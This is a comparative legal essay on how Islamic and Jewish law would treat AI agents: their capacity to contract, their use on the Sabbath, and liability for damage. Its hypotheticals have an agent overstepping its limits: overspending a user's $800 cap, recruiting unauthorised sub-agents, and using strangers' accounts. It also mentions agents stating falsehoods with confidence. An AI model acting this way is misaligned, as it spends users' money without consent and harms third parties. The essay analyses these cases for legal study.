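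To owe money, a person must have a dhimma, the legal personality to which jurists attach debts and claims. This is why someone with no money can still be a debtor. Taklif means being subject to religious duty. A person under taklif, called a mukallaf, is normally a sane adult and answers to God for what he does.

Writers on AI often conflate these ideas. *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 papers that scholars from 20 countries presented at a session of jurists in Doha in May 2025. The eight papers that deal mainly with capacity all deny that AI can be mukallaf, on the grounds that it lacks sound reason, free will and moral awareness. The review concludes that AI therefore has no dhimma and cannot validly make a contract.

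But an agent does not have to be mukallaf (bound by religious duties). Under the *Ottoman Majalla*, a codification of Hanafi law, a child with enough understanding can be an agent before puberty, and the rights and obligations under the contract fall on his principal. The Shafi'i school is stricter and ordinarily requires an agent to be able to make the same contract for himself. In Hanafi law, at least, whether an AI can be a wakil (agent) depends on whether it has discernment, not on whether it has religious duties.

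Under the same code's rules on minors, a discerning child knows that a seller gives up ownership and a buyer gains it, and can tell a gross overcharge from a slight one. Current AI agents, such as those that traded used goods in Anthropic's experiment, could probably pass such a test. Saparwadi and colleagues propose calling this competence "functional tamyiz", which a system shows when it checks a contract's conditions and rejects input that does not meet them. They deny that it amounts to reason, which in their view includes moral judgement and awareness of consequences. Whether an AI agent could count as discerning under the code depends largely on whether the rules describe a skill that anything might have or list signs by which an adult can recognise a maturing human mind, a distinction the jurists who wrote them had no occasion to make.

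### Resolution 258

The Doha session ended with the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By default, it allows people to develop and use AI, subject to six conditions. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful. AI must bring benefit and prevent harm. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights. It must not threaten individuals, society or national security. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

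The default rests on an old maxim that everything is permissible unless there is evidence against it. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* (Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, 2026) applies this maxim to AI in Islamic banking. It argues that any prohibition comes from how people use the technology, as when a fraudster impersonates someone with a deepfake video.

The resolution contains no rule on agency or liability. A Muslim may use a shopping agent within the six conditions, but the resolution does not settle whether the agent's purchases bind him. The academy's council recommended studying whether the law should grant AI legal personality. That recommendation leaves more room for debate than one might have expected, since all eight papers on capacity had denied that AI can be mukallaf.

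### AI as an instrument

Most Muslim writers treat AI as an instrument of the person who uses it. *The Legal Problem of the Term Intelligent Agent and the Legal Personality* argues that agency requires legal personality and capacity, and that objects have neither. The term "smart agent" came from programming and business, where people noticed that robots resemble agents but did not fully recognise what the word implies in law. Zulkepli and colleagues take the same view of AI in automated trading, where a system can rebalance a portfolio with no human involvement. They allow AI as a supporting tool but hold a human being or a legal entity, such as a bank, responsible for the trade.

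The theory works well for a vending machine. The owner sets the price, the customer puts in a coin, and jurists recognise an exchange by conduct (mu'ata) even though nobody has spoken. It also fits Fizzy, an AXA insurance product described by Saparwadi and colleagues, which automatically pays passengers when a flight is at least two hours late. In both cases people have agreed on the terms in advance.

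The instrument theory fits a shopping agent less well, because the agent makes choices that nobody has approved in advance. Ashaari and colleagues raise this difficulty about automated investment advisers, where perhaps nobody directly has the intention and consent that a contract requires when the system makes a trade. A defender of the theory can answer that the user consented beforehand to any deal within his limits. That covers a laptop at $800, but it gives the seller no basis for saying that the user consented to $950.

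### AI as a supervised wakil

Harman, Zainal and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil*, examine electronic wallets and investment platforms such as Wahed Invest, which uses algorithms to screen out businesses that Islamic law forbids. They conclude that AI may perform the functions of a wakil (agent) if people supervise it, its algorithms are transparent and someone is accountable. They recommend that qualified scholars audit such systems and that the systems be limited to tasks that need little interpretation. Their study reviews published work and does not test any system.

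Harman and colleagues concede that AI lacks ahliyya, 'aql and dhimma, so it cannot enter a wakala by itself. Their "Digital Wakil" is a smart tool that works for a legal body, and they consider it legitimate only if the institution that deploys it takes full responsibility. "Wakil" here describes the software's job more than its legal status, so their position is legally close to the instrument theory.

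The company that provides the software is a better candidate for the agent. A bank or a software developer has legal personality, can accept an appointment and can pay its debts. If the user appoints the company, and the company uses software to do the work, the ordinary rules of wakala apply and nobody has to decide whether software can reason. But the company may never have agreed to be the user's wakil, and its terms of service may rule this out.

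### The slave authorised to trade

Classical Islamic law let a master authorise his slave to trade. The slave could then make valid contracts, although he lacked the full legal capacity of a free man. In *Explanation of the smart slave theory in artificial intelligence contracts*, an article in a Semnan University journal, Seyyed Hoseini and Pooryoosofizade (2026) compare him with an AI system that learns. They argue that progress in AI has exposed weaknesses in the popular theory of smart tools. They prefer the authorised slave as the model for contracts that AI makes because his contracts had the capacity, intention and consent that a valid contract needs. The comparison is attractive because the slave, unlike a vending machine, used his own judgement but still traded on someone else's authority.

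In the *Diponegoro Law Review*, Saparwadi and colleagues use the same analogy for smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. They conclude that AI cannot be a party to a contract, because it lacks reason and full capacity. The contract can still be valid as a restricted agency (wakala muqayyada), in which the program's code and parameters set the limits of the agent's authority. The users must have full capacity, and the object of the contract must be lawful and clear. Liability falls on the principal, with guarantees and a common fund for cases that involve several businesses.

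Saparwadi and colleagues find validity easier to establish in Hanafi law than elsewhere, because they think program code can record an exchange of offer and acceptance to which people have already agreed, and Hanafis treat that exchange as the only essential element of a contract. The majority of jurists also count the parties as essential, and AI does not qualify as a party. The Hanafi approach suits Fizzy, whose code contains the whole agreement, better than a shopping agent, whose code does not specify the eventual seller and price.

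The analogy between AI and a slave supports Saparwadi and colleagues' conclusion about liability better than their conclusion about validity. To reason by analogy (qiyas), a jurist needs an effective cause ('illa) that the old case and the new one share. Saparwadi and colleagues choose dependence on an owner. This may explain why the owner has to pay, but not why the slave's contracts were valid. They were valid because he had reason as well as permission. Saparwadi and colleagues acknowledge that the slave lacked freedom rather than reason, whereas AI has no reason in the relevant sense.

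They are also inconsistent about who is liable when a system exceeds its mandate. In one passage, they say the principal may escape liability if the system behaves unforeseeably and violates its coded limits. Later they hold the human operator liable for any loss, including losses from bugs and prediction errors. The later passage follows more naturally from their analogy. A slave who exceeded his permission could owe the debt himself and pay it after he was freed. Software will never be freed to earn the money, so someone else has to owe the debt.

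In the Hanafi school, creditors could take the earnings of a slave authorised to trade and have him sold, but a master who had not guaranteed the slave's debts did not ordinarily owe whatever remained. Applied to AI, that rule would let creditors take the balance in the agent's account and then the software itself, though a copy of the software might be worth almost nothing.

Many readers will object to any argument that starts from slavery. The authorised slave was a human being owned by another person. Using his position as a template for software treats his bondage as a commercial device, and comparing him with a machine adds an insult. A jurist could reply that he is borrowing a rule about debts and contracts, not defending an institution that every Muslim-majority state has outlawed. Saparwadi and colleagues stress that the slave was a human being with reason and the prospect of freedom,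 and they classify AI as an object. With this distinction they answer the charge of equating the two, but they also give up the feature that made the slave a useful precedent.

The moral problem would get worse as the technology improved. Saparwadi and colleagues accept that an AI system with consciousness equivalent to human reason would justify a closer analogy, but such a system would also have the strongest claim not to be anyone's property.

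Jurists could avoid much of this without weakening the argument much if they started from the discerning child whose guardian permits him to trade, a case that Saparwadi and colleagues mention alongside the slave. Like the slave, the child makes real decisions without full legal capacity, and in Hanafi law he can already act as someone's agent. He is still a human being with some understanding, so the doubt about whether software has discernment remains.

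### A limited legal personality

Islamic law has long allowed some non-human entities to hold property. A waqf, or charitable endowment, has assets and obligations separate from those of the people who run it, and so does the public treasury. Contemporary jurists have accepted companies by analogy with these institutions. According to Ashaari and colleagues, one of the Doha papers proposed a legal entity for AI. Another suggested that jurists consider whether AI might have a limited capacity to hold rights and duties, or even to act in some settings. Its author would recognise AI's role in matters such as managing assets, but not in acts that require intention or moral awareness. *Towards Granting of Legal Personality to Autonomous Robots in the UAE* (2023) asks whether Dubai's guidelines on the legal accountability of AI systems are a first step towards personality.

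Legal personality has a practical appeal because an AI entity with its own funds would have a dhimma, so an unpaid seller could collect from it. Ashaari and colleagues object that a company has people who represent it and answer for it, whereas AI has no such structure. Saparwadi and colleagues worry that people would use the machine's personality to escape liability. They also argue that a legal subject would be entitled to worship, vote and go to school. This is a poor argument against limited personality, since a waqf does none of these things. *Investigating the Concept and Feasibility of Granting Moral and Legal Personality* points out that robots lack human freedom and responsibility, which again counts mainly against full personality.

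The comparison with a waqf is also imperfect because a waqf's legal personality lets it hold property and debts but not make decisions, so a human administrator has to sign the lease on a building it owns. An AI agent can negotiate a lease but cannot owe the rent. Registering the agent as a legal entity could make it liable for the rent, but jurists would still have to decide whether its agreement to the lease counted as a contract.

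### Acting without authority

A person who deals with someone else's property without permission is a fuduli, or unauthorised agent. In Hanafi law, his act can still take effect if the owner ratifies it. The Ottoman *Majalla* gives the example of a man selling another's property and then telling the owner. If the owner ratifies the sale, the law treats the seller as if the owner had appointed him beforehand.

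Hanafis and Malikis infer that an owner can approve an unauthorised sale afterwards from a report about Urwa al-Bariqi, to whom Muhammad gave one dinar to buy a sheep. Urwa bought two sheep with it, sold one for a dinar, and came back with a sheep and the dinar. Muhammad blessed him. Shafi'is and Hanbalis generally hold an unauthorised sale void, and they can explain the story by saying that Urwa already had general authority.

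The Ottoman code treats buying and selling differently when an agent breaks a price limit. If he sells for too little, the sale awaits the principal's approval, but if he pays too much, the goods become his own. The difference makes sense because an agent who overpays can keep the goods and owe the price himself, whereas he cannot sell the principal's goods as his own.

### The $950 laptop

Variant A would be simple if the agent were human. The code includes almost the same case, in which a man tells his agent to buy a certain house for 10,000 piastres, the agent pays more, and the house belongs to the agent. Likewise, the user would owe nothing, and the agent would own the $950 laptop. If the user had set no price, the agent could bind him to a slight overcharge, but with a limit of $800, even a price of $801 would release him. A laptop bought for $700 would belong to the user, but a tablet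 would not at any price, because he asked for a laptop.

An AI agent cannot own the laptop or owe the price, so the result depends on what a jurist takes the agent to be.

| View of the AI agent | Result when it pays $950 |
|---|---|
| Instrument of the user | The user is the only possible buyer, but he did not consent to this price |
| Tool of a company that is the user's wakil | The company has bought the laptop |
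| Equivalent of an authorised slave | The agent can never pay, so the owner bears the loss or the seller does |
| Limited legal personality | The AI entity has bought the laptop, if its decision counts as a contract |

Treating the company as the wakil is the simplest answer, because the company can own a laptop and refund $950. It would also give the company a good reason to make its spending limits work. A court could reach this result only if the company had accepted the role, expressly or by its conduct.

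If it had not, the fuduli rule fits best. Hanafi jurists can allow even a purchase to await another person's approval when the buyer makes the contract in that person's name, and an AI agent that gives the seller the user's name and card details arguably does this. The user could then keep the laptop at $950 or refuse it. In Jewish law, an agent's disclosure that he was buying for someone else let the principal cancel. Under the Hanafi rule, disclosure would also let the user accept the purchase.

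A strict jurist could object that a fuduli needs capacity too, so there is nothing for the user to ratify. This might change little in practice. If the seller delivers the laptop and the user knowingly keeps it at $950, they have made a contract by conduct. If the user returns it, there was no sale. But he is then worse off than a principal under the Ottoman code, whose agent often paid first and asked for the money afterwards. The AI agent has already charged the user's card, so he has to recover the $950 from a seller who did nothing wrong. Daman, the Islamic law of liability, governs who pays for any loss in the process.

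### Passing the job to another agent

Under the *Ottoman Majalla*, an agent may not appoint another agent unless the principal has authorised it or told him to act as he thinks fit. In variant B, the user said nothing about helpers, so the second agent has no authority to buy the user a laptop, even for $700. The purchase binds the user only if he approves it.

Suppose the user had ticked a box allowing his agent to use other agents. The second agent would then be the user's agent, not the first agent's, and would keep its authority if the user dismissed the first. A user who shuts down the agent he started would have to notify each agent it had recruited to dismiss them too, and he may not know that they exist. The first agent had authority to spend only $800 and presumably could not pass on more, so a second agent that paid $950 would exceed the user's mandate even if no one had told it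 about the limit.

The first agent might also hire a human to collect and pay for the laptop. If software lacks legal capacity, it cannot appoint him as anyone's agent. But he has legal capacity himself, so if he buys the laptop in the user's name, he is a fuduli in the ordinary sense and the user can ratify the purchase. If he buys it in his own name, he owes the seller the price and owns the laptop unless the user agrees to take it over.

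## When an AI agent's work counts as its owner's: the Sabbath rulings

Jewish law forbids Jews to do certain kinds of work, including ploughing, grinding, cooking and writing, from before sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday. Much work continues without the person who started it, so rabbis have had to decide when it still counts as that person's work. Someone who keeps the Sabbath needs a yes-or-no answer by Friday afternoon, whereas a judge in a damages case can divide a loss between two people after the event.

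Dan Friedman, a former executive editor of the Forward, wrote in J., a Jewish newspaper in California, that his AI assistant found and sorted news articles for him seven days a week. He did not know whether he should have paused it on Saturdays, and he found almost nowhere to ask. Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* (2026) discussed a viral post about an agent whose user last prompted it on Friday afternoon. Dani Pattiz, a student at the Reform movement's rabbinical seminary, thought the user could let it run, because religious Jews already set electrical devices in advance. But observant Jews sometimes avoid a permitted act because it looks like a forbidden one.

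### The water mill

In the Mishnah, as Sefaria explains it, two schools of early rabbis disagree about starting a job on Friday that will continue by itself on the Sabbath. The school of Shammai requires enough time for the job to finish before the Sabbath begins. The law follows the school of Hillel, which has no such requirement, so a person may leave dyes to soak, set traps or send clothes to a non-Jewish launderer on Friday. Hadran's *Shabbat 18* translates an early text with more examples, such as opening a channel at nightfall so that water fills a garden all the next day. But the same text forbids putting wheat into a water mill unless the mill will finish grinding on Friday.

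Water does the work in both cases, but Rabba explains in the Talmud that the mill is different because its noise shows contempt for the Sabbath. Some commentators add that a passer-by would think the owner was working, according to the Jewish Theological Seminary's *Babylonian Talmud Shabbat 18a*. Rav Yosef instead reasons that a Jew's tools must rest on the Sabbath, as their owner must.

The Talmud then tests Rav Yosef's reason against the permitted cases. A fishing net may stay in the water because it does nothing and the fish swims into it. On this view only a tool that performs an action has to rest, which would be a reason to require an AI agent to rest. But the Talmud goes on to attribute the duty to let tools rest to Shammai's school alone. Hillel's school lets a tool work on the Sabbath even if it performs an action, so later authorities read Rav Yosef as permitting the mill in practice.

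Dafyomi.co.il's *May One Cause That Noise Will Be Made on Shabbos?* describes how the codes treated this dispute. Karo permits loading the mill just before dark. Isserles reports a stricter custom against noisy machines but relaxes it when the owner would otherwise lose money. The *Magen Avraham*, a seventeenth-century commentary, notes that Rabba would have made no exception for a loss. Isserles also permits a clock that strikes the hours, because everyone knows that people set their clocks on Friday. The objection to noise therefore depends largely on what listeners will infer from it.

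The two considerations can lead to different rulings on household machines. Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, a leading Israeli authority, allowed someone to start a washing machine just before midday on the eve of Passover, although doing laundry is forbidden after midday, because what matters is when he started the machine. But contemporary rabbis have ruled against leaving noisy appliances running at home over the Sabbath, even if someone started them on Friday.

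### Vending machines, online shops and timers

Unlike the mill, a vending machine makes sales, and in the early twentieth century rabbis debated whether a Jew could leave one working on the Sabbath for non-Jewish customers. Some prohibited it because the owner would be a party to a sale that took effect that day, no matter how early he had stocked the machine. Others, whose view prevailed, permitted it. They compared the machine to the water channel and added that the customer starts each purchase while the owner does nothing.

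Many later authorities extended this permission to online shops. Some argued that the buyer might not own the goods until delivery, so an order placed on Saturday is only a commitment to complete a sale later. Others distinguished online shops from vending machines, because a vending machine's owner has finished his part once he has filled it, while an online seller still has to pack and ship the order. Many observant sellers rely on the lenient view and leave their sites open on the Sabbath, provided nobody intervenes that day.

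A water channel is already flowing when the Sabbath begins, but a timer starts something new during it, and some rabbis objected to timers on that ground. Others worried that people would adjust the timer on the Sabbath, or that neighbours would suspect them of having switched on the appliance by hand, though that suspicion faded as timers became common. The accepted ruling now allows people to set timers before the Sabbath. Some authorities still permit timers only for household needs, because a business that keeps working weakens the atmosphere of the day.

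These precedents support, at best, a hesitant permission to use AI agents on the Sabbath. As long as people rarely use agents for a particular job, a rabbi would find it difficult to permit this on the Sabbath, because others would not assume that the owner had arranged everything on Friday. Wider use would ease this concern, as it did for timers. But an agent that visibly conducts its owner's affairs all day may still detract from the holiness of the Sabbath, even if every step is technically lawful. It is prudent to ask a competent rabbi about the specific case.

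### The ox and the donkey

Mills and timers make no choices, so rabbis have looked to animals for a comparison with something that does. Under the Talmud, a man is fully liable if he ploughs with his animal on the Sabbath, but not if he loads a moving donkey and drives it along, although carrying goods from one domain to another is also forbidden work. The difference is partly technical, because full liability for carrying requires the same person to lift the object, carry it and set it down.

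Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, explains the difference by the man's control over the animal. In Nevins's translation, the ox under the yoke is no more than "a tool in the hands of an artisan", and the ploughing is the man's work. The donkey walks of its own accord, even if it pays some attention to its driver.

The Israeli rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka applied this contrast to self-driving cars in a 2018 article on damages, which Nevins summarises. An earlier authority, Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, had held people liable for cars and motorised ploughs they set in motion, even after they took their hands off the controls. Sprung and Malka replied that a self-driving car stops, turns and changes its route in ways its passenger neither controls nor foresees, so it may be closer to the donkey than to the ox. On this reasoning, the more a machine decides for itself,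 the less its acts belong to the person who sent it. Sprung and Malka did not discuss Sabbath journeys, but Nevins inferred that a passenger would also not be responsible for forbidden work the car did on the way.

The donkey is an awkward precedent for leaving an AI agent running on the Sabbath, because the Torah commands Jews to let their animals rest that day. According to Dafyomi.co.il, Karo notes that even the rabbis who permit a water mill forbid a mill turned by an animal. To permit an AI agent, a rabbi would have to compare it to a donkey when deciding whose work it was doing, and to a water mill when deciding whether it had to rest. He could argue that the duty to rest animals concerns living creatures, whereas software does not get tired, but no single precedent supports both comparisons.

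### Requests on the Sabbath and arrangements before it

Nevins considers two opposing arguments. If the law of agency makes a machine its user's tool, the user may not ask it, or even allow it, to do forbidden work for him. Under the law of damages, the work is only partly the user's, because the machine's own decisions come between his wish and the result. Nevins settles on partial responsibility and places the use of smart machines under shvut, a class of rabbinic prohibitions that protect the restfulness of the Sabbath and are less severe than the biblical ones.

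He compares speaking to a machine with asking a non-Jew to work, which the rabbis also restrict. Speaking to a machine should be at least as easy to permit. The Talmud advises a traveller still on the road when the Sabbath begins to tie his purse to a donkey rather than give it to a child, because the child is a person and the donkey is not.

How the user gives the instruction matters too. Typing is a form of writing, which biblical law forbids on the Sabbath except to save a life. Speaking to a machine that works out its own course of action falls under shvut, so illness, frailty, human dignity or the needs of a commandment can justify it. Nevins would let a disabled person arrange a ride in a self-driving car within the Sabbath travel limit. He would not let anyone order services for the following week, because preparing for weekdays on the Sabbath is forbidden.

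His first ruling is therefore that, during the Sabbath, a Jew should not ask a smart machine to do forbidden work unless he has a reason of that kind. He may arrange the same work on Friday without such a reason, provided the arrangement is clear and the work does not undermine the experience of the Sabbath.

Orthodox rabbis have disagreed sharply about whether to permit travel in self-driving cars on the Sabbath, Grossman reports. Eitan Kopiatzky thinks that, under most medieval interpretations, the Talmud's ban on boarding a ship shortly before the Sabbath might not cover a self-driving car. But he would limit any permission to a car with a "Sabbath mode" that the passenger sets in advance and cannot change. Yaakov Ariel objects to discussing even this limited permission in public. He would treat anyone who travels in such a car on the Sabbath as publicly desecrating the day, because he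 fears that permitting such travel would eliminate the Sabbath.

### An unplanned purchase on Saturday

Suppose a user asks an agent on Friday afternoon to get him a working used laptop for no more than $800 in total. The agent buys one for $700 before sunset. On Saturday morning the seller writes that the charger is missing, and the agent orders one from another shop for $30. The user is at synagogue and had not thought about chargers.

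| Precedent | Feature that decides it | The charger |
|---|---|---|
| Water channel | The process began before the Sabbath | The agent started on Friday, but this purchase began on Saturday |
| Water mill | Noise, and what people infer from it | Nobody hears anything, but the shop gets an order in the user's name |
| Vending machine | The customer starts the sale | The user's own agent starts it |
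| Online shop | Ownership may pass only on delivery, and nobody intervenes | The charger arrives on Tuesday, and the user does nothing on Saturday |
| Timer | The owner fixed the action beforehand, and custom accepts it | He fixed only a goal and a limit |
| Laden donkey | It walks of its own accord | The agent decided to buy the charger |

The agent's initiative makes it less like a timer and more like a donkey. Someone who sets a timer has chosen the lamp and the hour, so he has done everything by Friday. The laptop buyer cannot quite say the same, because on Friday nobody had decided to buy a charger. On Sprung and Malka's reasoning, however, the purchase is not his work for that very reason. A rabbi who relies on Friday's arrangement would want the agent to follow a fixed shopping list, while one who relies on the machine's independence would be less worried if the agent chose what to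 buy.

Nevins's responsum contains the same tension. Nevins permits arrangements made on Friday, but he also applies shvut to someone who passively lets a system start actions for him on the Sabbath without instruction. Buying the charger fits both descriptions. A reasonable test could be whether the purchase serves the task the user set on Friday. The charger passes because the laptop will not work without it, while a camera the agent happened to find at a good price would not. Nevins does not make this distinction, but it would make his requirement of prior arrangement somewhat more specific.

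A cautious user could avoid the problem by telling the agent to search on Saturday and wait until nightfall to place orders, but he still could not supervise it. Rav Hisda required anyone who sent food by elephant to stand and watch, whereas the permission for online shops depends on the owner staying out of the process. A user who follows that permission may have to leave his agent unsupervised for a whole day, which is the kind of delegation Nevins warned against in his 2025 commentary.

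### Why Sabbath attribution does not settle responsibility

Sabbath law is concerned with whether a person has rested, so the donkey rule does not support a general theory of responsibility in which a user answers for less as his agent becomes more autonomous. Flour that a mill grinds on Saturday harms nobody, but if an agent uses a stranger's account that day, the stranger is wronged whether or not the user was resting. If a farmer opens a water channel on Friday and it floods his neighbour's cellar the next morning, he has not worked on the Sabbath, but a court still has to decide who pays for the damage.

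Jewish law already treats the donkey differently in Sabbath law and in the law of damages. Its driver escapes full liability for Sabbath work because it walks by itself, yet its owner may have to pay for ordinary damage it does by itself, as Nevins acknowledges. He also observes that rabbis habitually seek leniencies in Sabbath law that they do not apply elsewhere. One example is Isserles's allowance for financial loss, which makes sense when a mill owner would lose money by stopping the mill but could not excuse him from paying for someone else's loss.

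A prohibition does not establish responsibility either. Rabba would stop the mill because of its noise, and Ariel would ban the car to preserve the Sabbath. Neither reason depends on the grinding or driving being the owner's own act. A rabbi who tells a user to switch off an AI agent on Friday has therefore not decided whether the user is to blame for what it does during the week.

Applying the donkey rule to moral blame would also reward carelessness, since a user could reduce his guilt by choosing the agent he controlled least. Nevins does not use it that way. In the same responsum, he lowers the severity of Sabbath work done through a machine but insists that some human must answer for the harm a machine causes.

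## Who is liable when a delegated system does harm

To decide who pays for damage, rabbis look first at the kind of thing that caused it, such as an animal, a hole in the road or a fire. Muslim jurists look first at how directly a person's own act led to the loss. Under both systems, a court can make people pay for harm they did not intend, but victims sometimes get nothing.

### The ox, the pit and the fire

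The Book of Exodus requires people to pay for harm caused by an ox that gores, a pit they leave uncovered or a fire that spreads to a neighbour's grain. In Bava Kamma, the Talmudic tractate on damages, the rabbis classify other hazards by comparing them with these.

An owner should expect his ox to eat a neighbour's crops or tread on the neighbour's pots, because oxen normally do such things. He pays in full, even the first time, for such damage on the victim's property, but not for damage in the street, where animals have a right to walk. The rules for goring are different because a tame ox does not normally gore, and they depend on the animal's history of goring.

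A person who digs a pit pays for an animal that falls into it, but not for objects that break there. He is liable even if he dug the pit in a public road that he does not own. A person who lights a fire pays if an ordinary wind carries it next door, but an exceptional gust reduces or removes his liability.

In Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a set of texts for teachers, one group of students argues that AI is a pit, another an ox and another a fire. It describes the pit as under its owner's direct control, the ox as somewhat unpredictable and the fire as utterly unpredictable. This ranking does not match the law very well. A person who lights a fire pays for the damage because he could have predicted that the wind would blow, and an ox's owner pays more for habitual harm than for unexpected harm. The sheet also compares an unsafe model to a pit that other people may fall into. The comparison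 suits a developer, who creates a hazard for others to encounter, but it could also release the developer from paying if a faulty agent ruined a customer's equipment, because liability for a pit excludes broken objects.

### An ox's record

Rabbis call an ox that gores for the first time *tam*, innocent. Its owner pays half the damage, up to the value of the ox. Once the ox is *mu'ad*, forewarned, the owner pays for all the damage, from his other property if necessary. An ox becomes forewarned after it has gored on three days and witnesses have testified to this before a court and the owner.

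Suppose an AI system worth $3,000 does $10,000 of damage in a way nobody has seen before. If a rabbi treats it as an ox, the owner owes half the damage, but no more than the system is worth, so he pays $3,000. If the system were worth $8,000, he would pay $5,000. If the $3,000 system has already failed in the same way on three days, and the owner has had proper warning, he owes the full $10,000.

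Capping liability at the value of the ox worked tolerably when the usual victim was another ox. But an AI agent on a $20 subscription can do thousands of dollars' worth of damage. If a court valued the agent at the price of the subscription, the victim of a first failure would recover almost nothing.

Nevins notes that the victim may also have trouble collecting half-damages. The accepted view in the Talmud is that half-damages are a fine, and someone who admits to conduct that carries a fine does not have to pay it. He infers that the owner of a self-driving car who reports an accident to the authorities might owe nothing. This exemption rewards honesty, which could encourage companies to report failures, but it leaves the victim without the payment. Rabbinical courts today also generally lack the authority to impose such fines.

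Nevins also suggests that an owner would bear only partial responsibility for the common damage a machine does by itself. This understates the rule for animals that eat or trample things, which requires the owner to pay in full for damage on the victim's property. AI agents are known to misread instructions and state falsehoods with confidence. A rabbi who regarded these errors as normal behaviour for an agent could make its owner pay in full the first time they caused damage.

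Some of the rules about oxen suit software better than others. An ox with a record of goring oxen is not forewarned for other animals, so an agent that often overspends would not be forewarned for using strangers' accounts. A forewarned ox becomes innocent again when it changes owners, which would be a bad rule for software that behaves the same way for its next customer. An ox also becomes innocent again if children handle it and it does not gore them. A company does something similar when it tests a repaired model by trying to provoke the old failure.

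It is less clear whose record counts when thousands of people run copies of the same model. A user may never have seen it fail, while the developer has received hundreds of reports. It seems sensible to conclude that only the developer has been warned, although the rabbis, who were discussing oxen, had no reason to consider this case.

### Arrows or property

In Bava Kamma 22a, Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish, who taught in third-century Palestine, disagree about why a person must pay for damage caused by his fire. Rabbi Yohanan compares the fire to the person's arrows, which do damage by his own force after they leave his hand. Resh Lakish compares it to the person's property, such as an ox, because fire, unlike an arrow, does not travel by the person's force. Rabbi Yohanan objects that a flame, unlike property, has no substance.

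The dispute affects how much an injured person receives. A man who wounds someone with his own hand or arrow owes for pain, medical costs, lost work and humiliation as well as for the injury itself. An owner whose animal wounds someone owes only for the injury. The law follows Rabbi Yohanan, so Maimonides makes the person who lit the fire pay for all five. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot would therefore receive considerably more if a rabbi compared the robot to a fire rather than an ox.

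Rabbi Yohanan's theory that a fire is like an arrow shot by the person who lit it has a limit. The Talmud considers a case in which a wall should have stopped the fire but fell for an unrelated reason. Beyond the wall, the fire no longer counts as the person's arrow, but he must still pay if he could have rebuilt the wall and did not. A company that runs an AI agent in a closed software environment relies on a similar barrier. If that barrier failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, this precedent would make the company's liability depend on whether it had the chance to notice and repair the gap.

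### Indirect damage

Liability also weakens when other events come between a person's act and the harm. The Talmud discusses a man who ties someone up in the path of a stream and releases the water. The court convicts him of murder if the water strikes the victim directly, but not if it flows some distance first, because the victim then dies by a "second force".

In the law of damages, rabbis call indirect causation *grama*, and a court does not award compensation for it, except in cases called *garmi*. According to Nevins, damage generally has to be direct, immediate and certain to count as garmi. Judges have found it hard to state a principle that explains every case. Grossman cites Isaac ben Abraham of Dampierre, a medieval French commentator, who explained garmi as a penalty that the rabbis imposed for common kinds of damage, to stop people from openly harming one another. The Shakh accepted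 this explanation and cautiously concluded that judges should apply the penalty only to cases in the Talmud.

On that view a rabbinical court cannot add AI to the list, however common the damage becomes. Grossman also reports a much bolder ruling by Mendel Shafran, a contemporary Israeli rabbinical judge, about an obstetrician whose negligence had left a baby disabled. Shafran allowed the family to sue in a secular court, which recognises much larger claims than Jewish law does, because otherwise a doctor could treat observant Jews negligently and lose nothing. A rabbi could apply similar reasoning to AI companies.

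The rabbis forbid indirect damage even where they do not award compensation for it. The Talmud draws this rule from the case of a man who must keep his ladder away from a neighbour's dovecote, because a mongoose might climb it and reach the birds. The neighbour can object to the ladder before he has lost any pigeons. By analogy, people at risk from an AI agent might have grounds to stop a company from deploying it, although they could not claim compensation from the company after the harm occurred.

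### The case for exempting passengers

Sprung and Malka, the rabbis who compared a self-driving car to a donkey, argue that the passenger does not owe anything for damage on the way. As Nevins summarises their article, they have several reasons:

1. A person who sets a dog on an enemy does wrong, but the damage is not fully his unless he directly controls the animal, because the dog directs its own attack.
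2. The car's own decisions are a second force between the passenger's request and the collision.
3. In the Mishnah a person is "always forewarned" and pays for what he breaks even in his sleep. This assumes that he controls the act, whereas a passenger controls very little.
4. People who use a public place accept some risk. Two runners who collide in a park do not owe each other anything unless one of them was reckless.
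5. The damage is neither immediate nor certain enough to count as garmi.

Grossman also reports a more general argument from the same article, that nobody is liable without some fault and that a passenger is not at fault if the authorities consider the car safe. He is not convinced, because Nahmanides makes a man pay for the damage he does when an extraordinary wind blows him off a roof, and Grossman sees no reason to treat a passenger more leniently. Sprung and Malka rely on a letter from Asher Weiss, a leading Israeli authority, who thinks Nahmanides meant only a man who could have avoided the situation to begin with. But a passenger could have avoided the collision by walking, so the argument depends heavily on treating official approval of the car as proof that he did nothing wrong in ordering it.

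Nevins calls Sprung and Malka's presentation excellent but thinks their project too limited. They do not settle whether the machine is an extension of its owner or an independent actor. They also do not ask whether rabbis should class such machines as innocent or forewarned, or how engineers might build Jewish principles into them. Whether a machine is forewarned matters most for liability, because an accident that no passenger could have expected in a car's first month may be predictable after a year of reports.

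The exemption also fits AI agents less well than cars. A passenger chooses a destination, but the user of a shopping agent may also decide which accounts and passwords it can access. Usually no public authority has certified the agent as safe. Someone who runs in a park accepts the risk of a collision, but a stranger whose account an agent uses may never have heard of the agent.

### Direct and indirect causes in Islamic law

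A Malay-language study of robot-assisted surgery, *Tanggungjawab Perubatan dalam Pembedahan yang Dibantu Robot Menurut Perspektif Etika Islam* (Yunos, Wan Saifuddin and colleagues, 2025), takes four sources of daman, the duty to make good a loss, from the fourteenth-century jurist al-Zarkashi. They are a contract, possession of someone else's property, destruction, and keeping an owner from his property. Articles 90 to 94 of the Ottoman *Majalla* set out the basic rules for harm to other people's property.

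| Article | Rule | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | If one person causes a loss directly and another indirectly, the direct actor pays | One man digs a well in the road and another throws a sheep into it: the thrower pays |
| 91 | A person does not owe compensation for doing what the law permits | A sheep strays into a well that a man dug on his own land |
| 92 | A direct actor pays even if he did not intend the harm | A man slips and falls on someone's pots |
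| 93 | An indirect cause pays only if he acted deliberately | A man frightens a horse on purpose, and it runs off |
| 94 | Nobody pays for harm that an animal does of its own accord | A cat eats a neighbour's pigeon |

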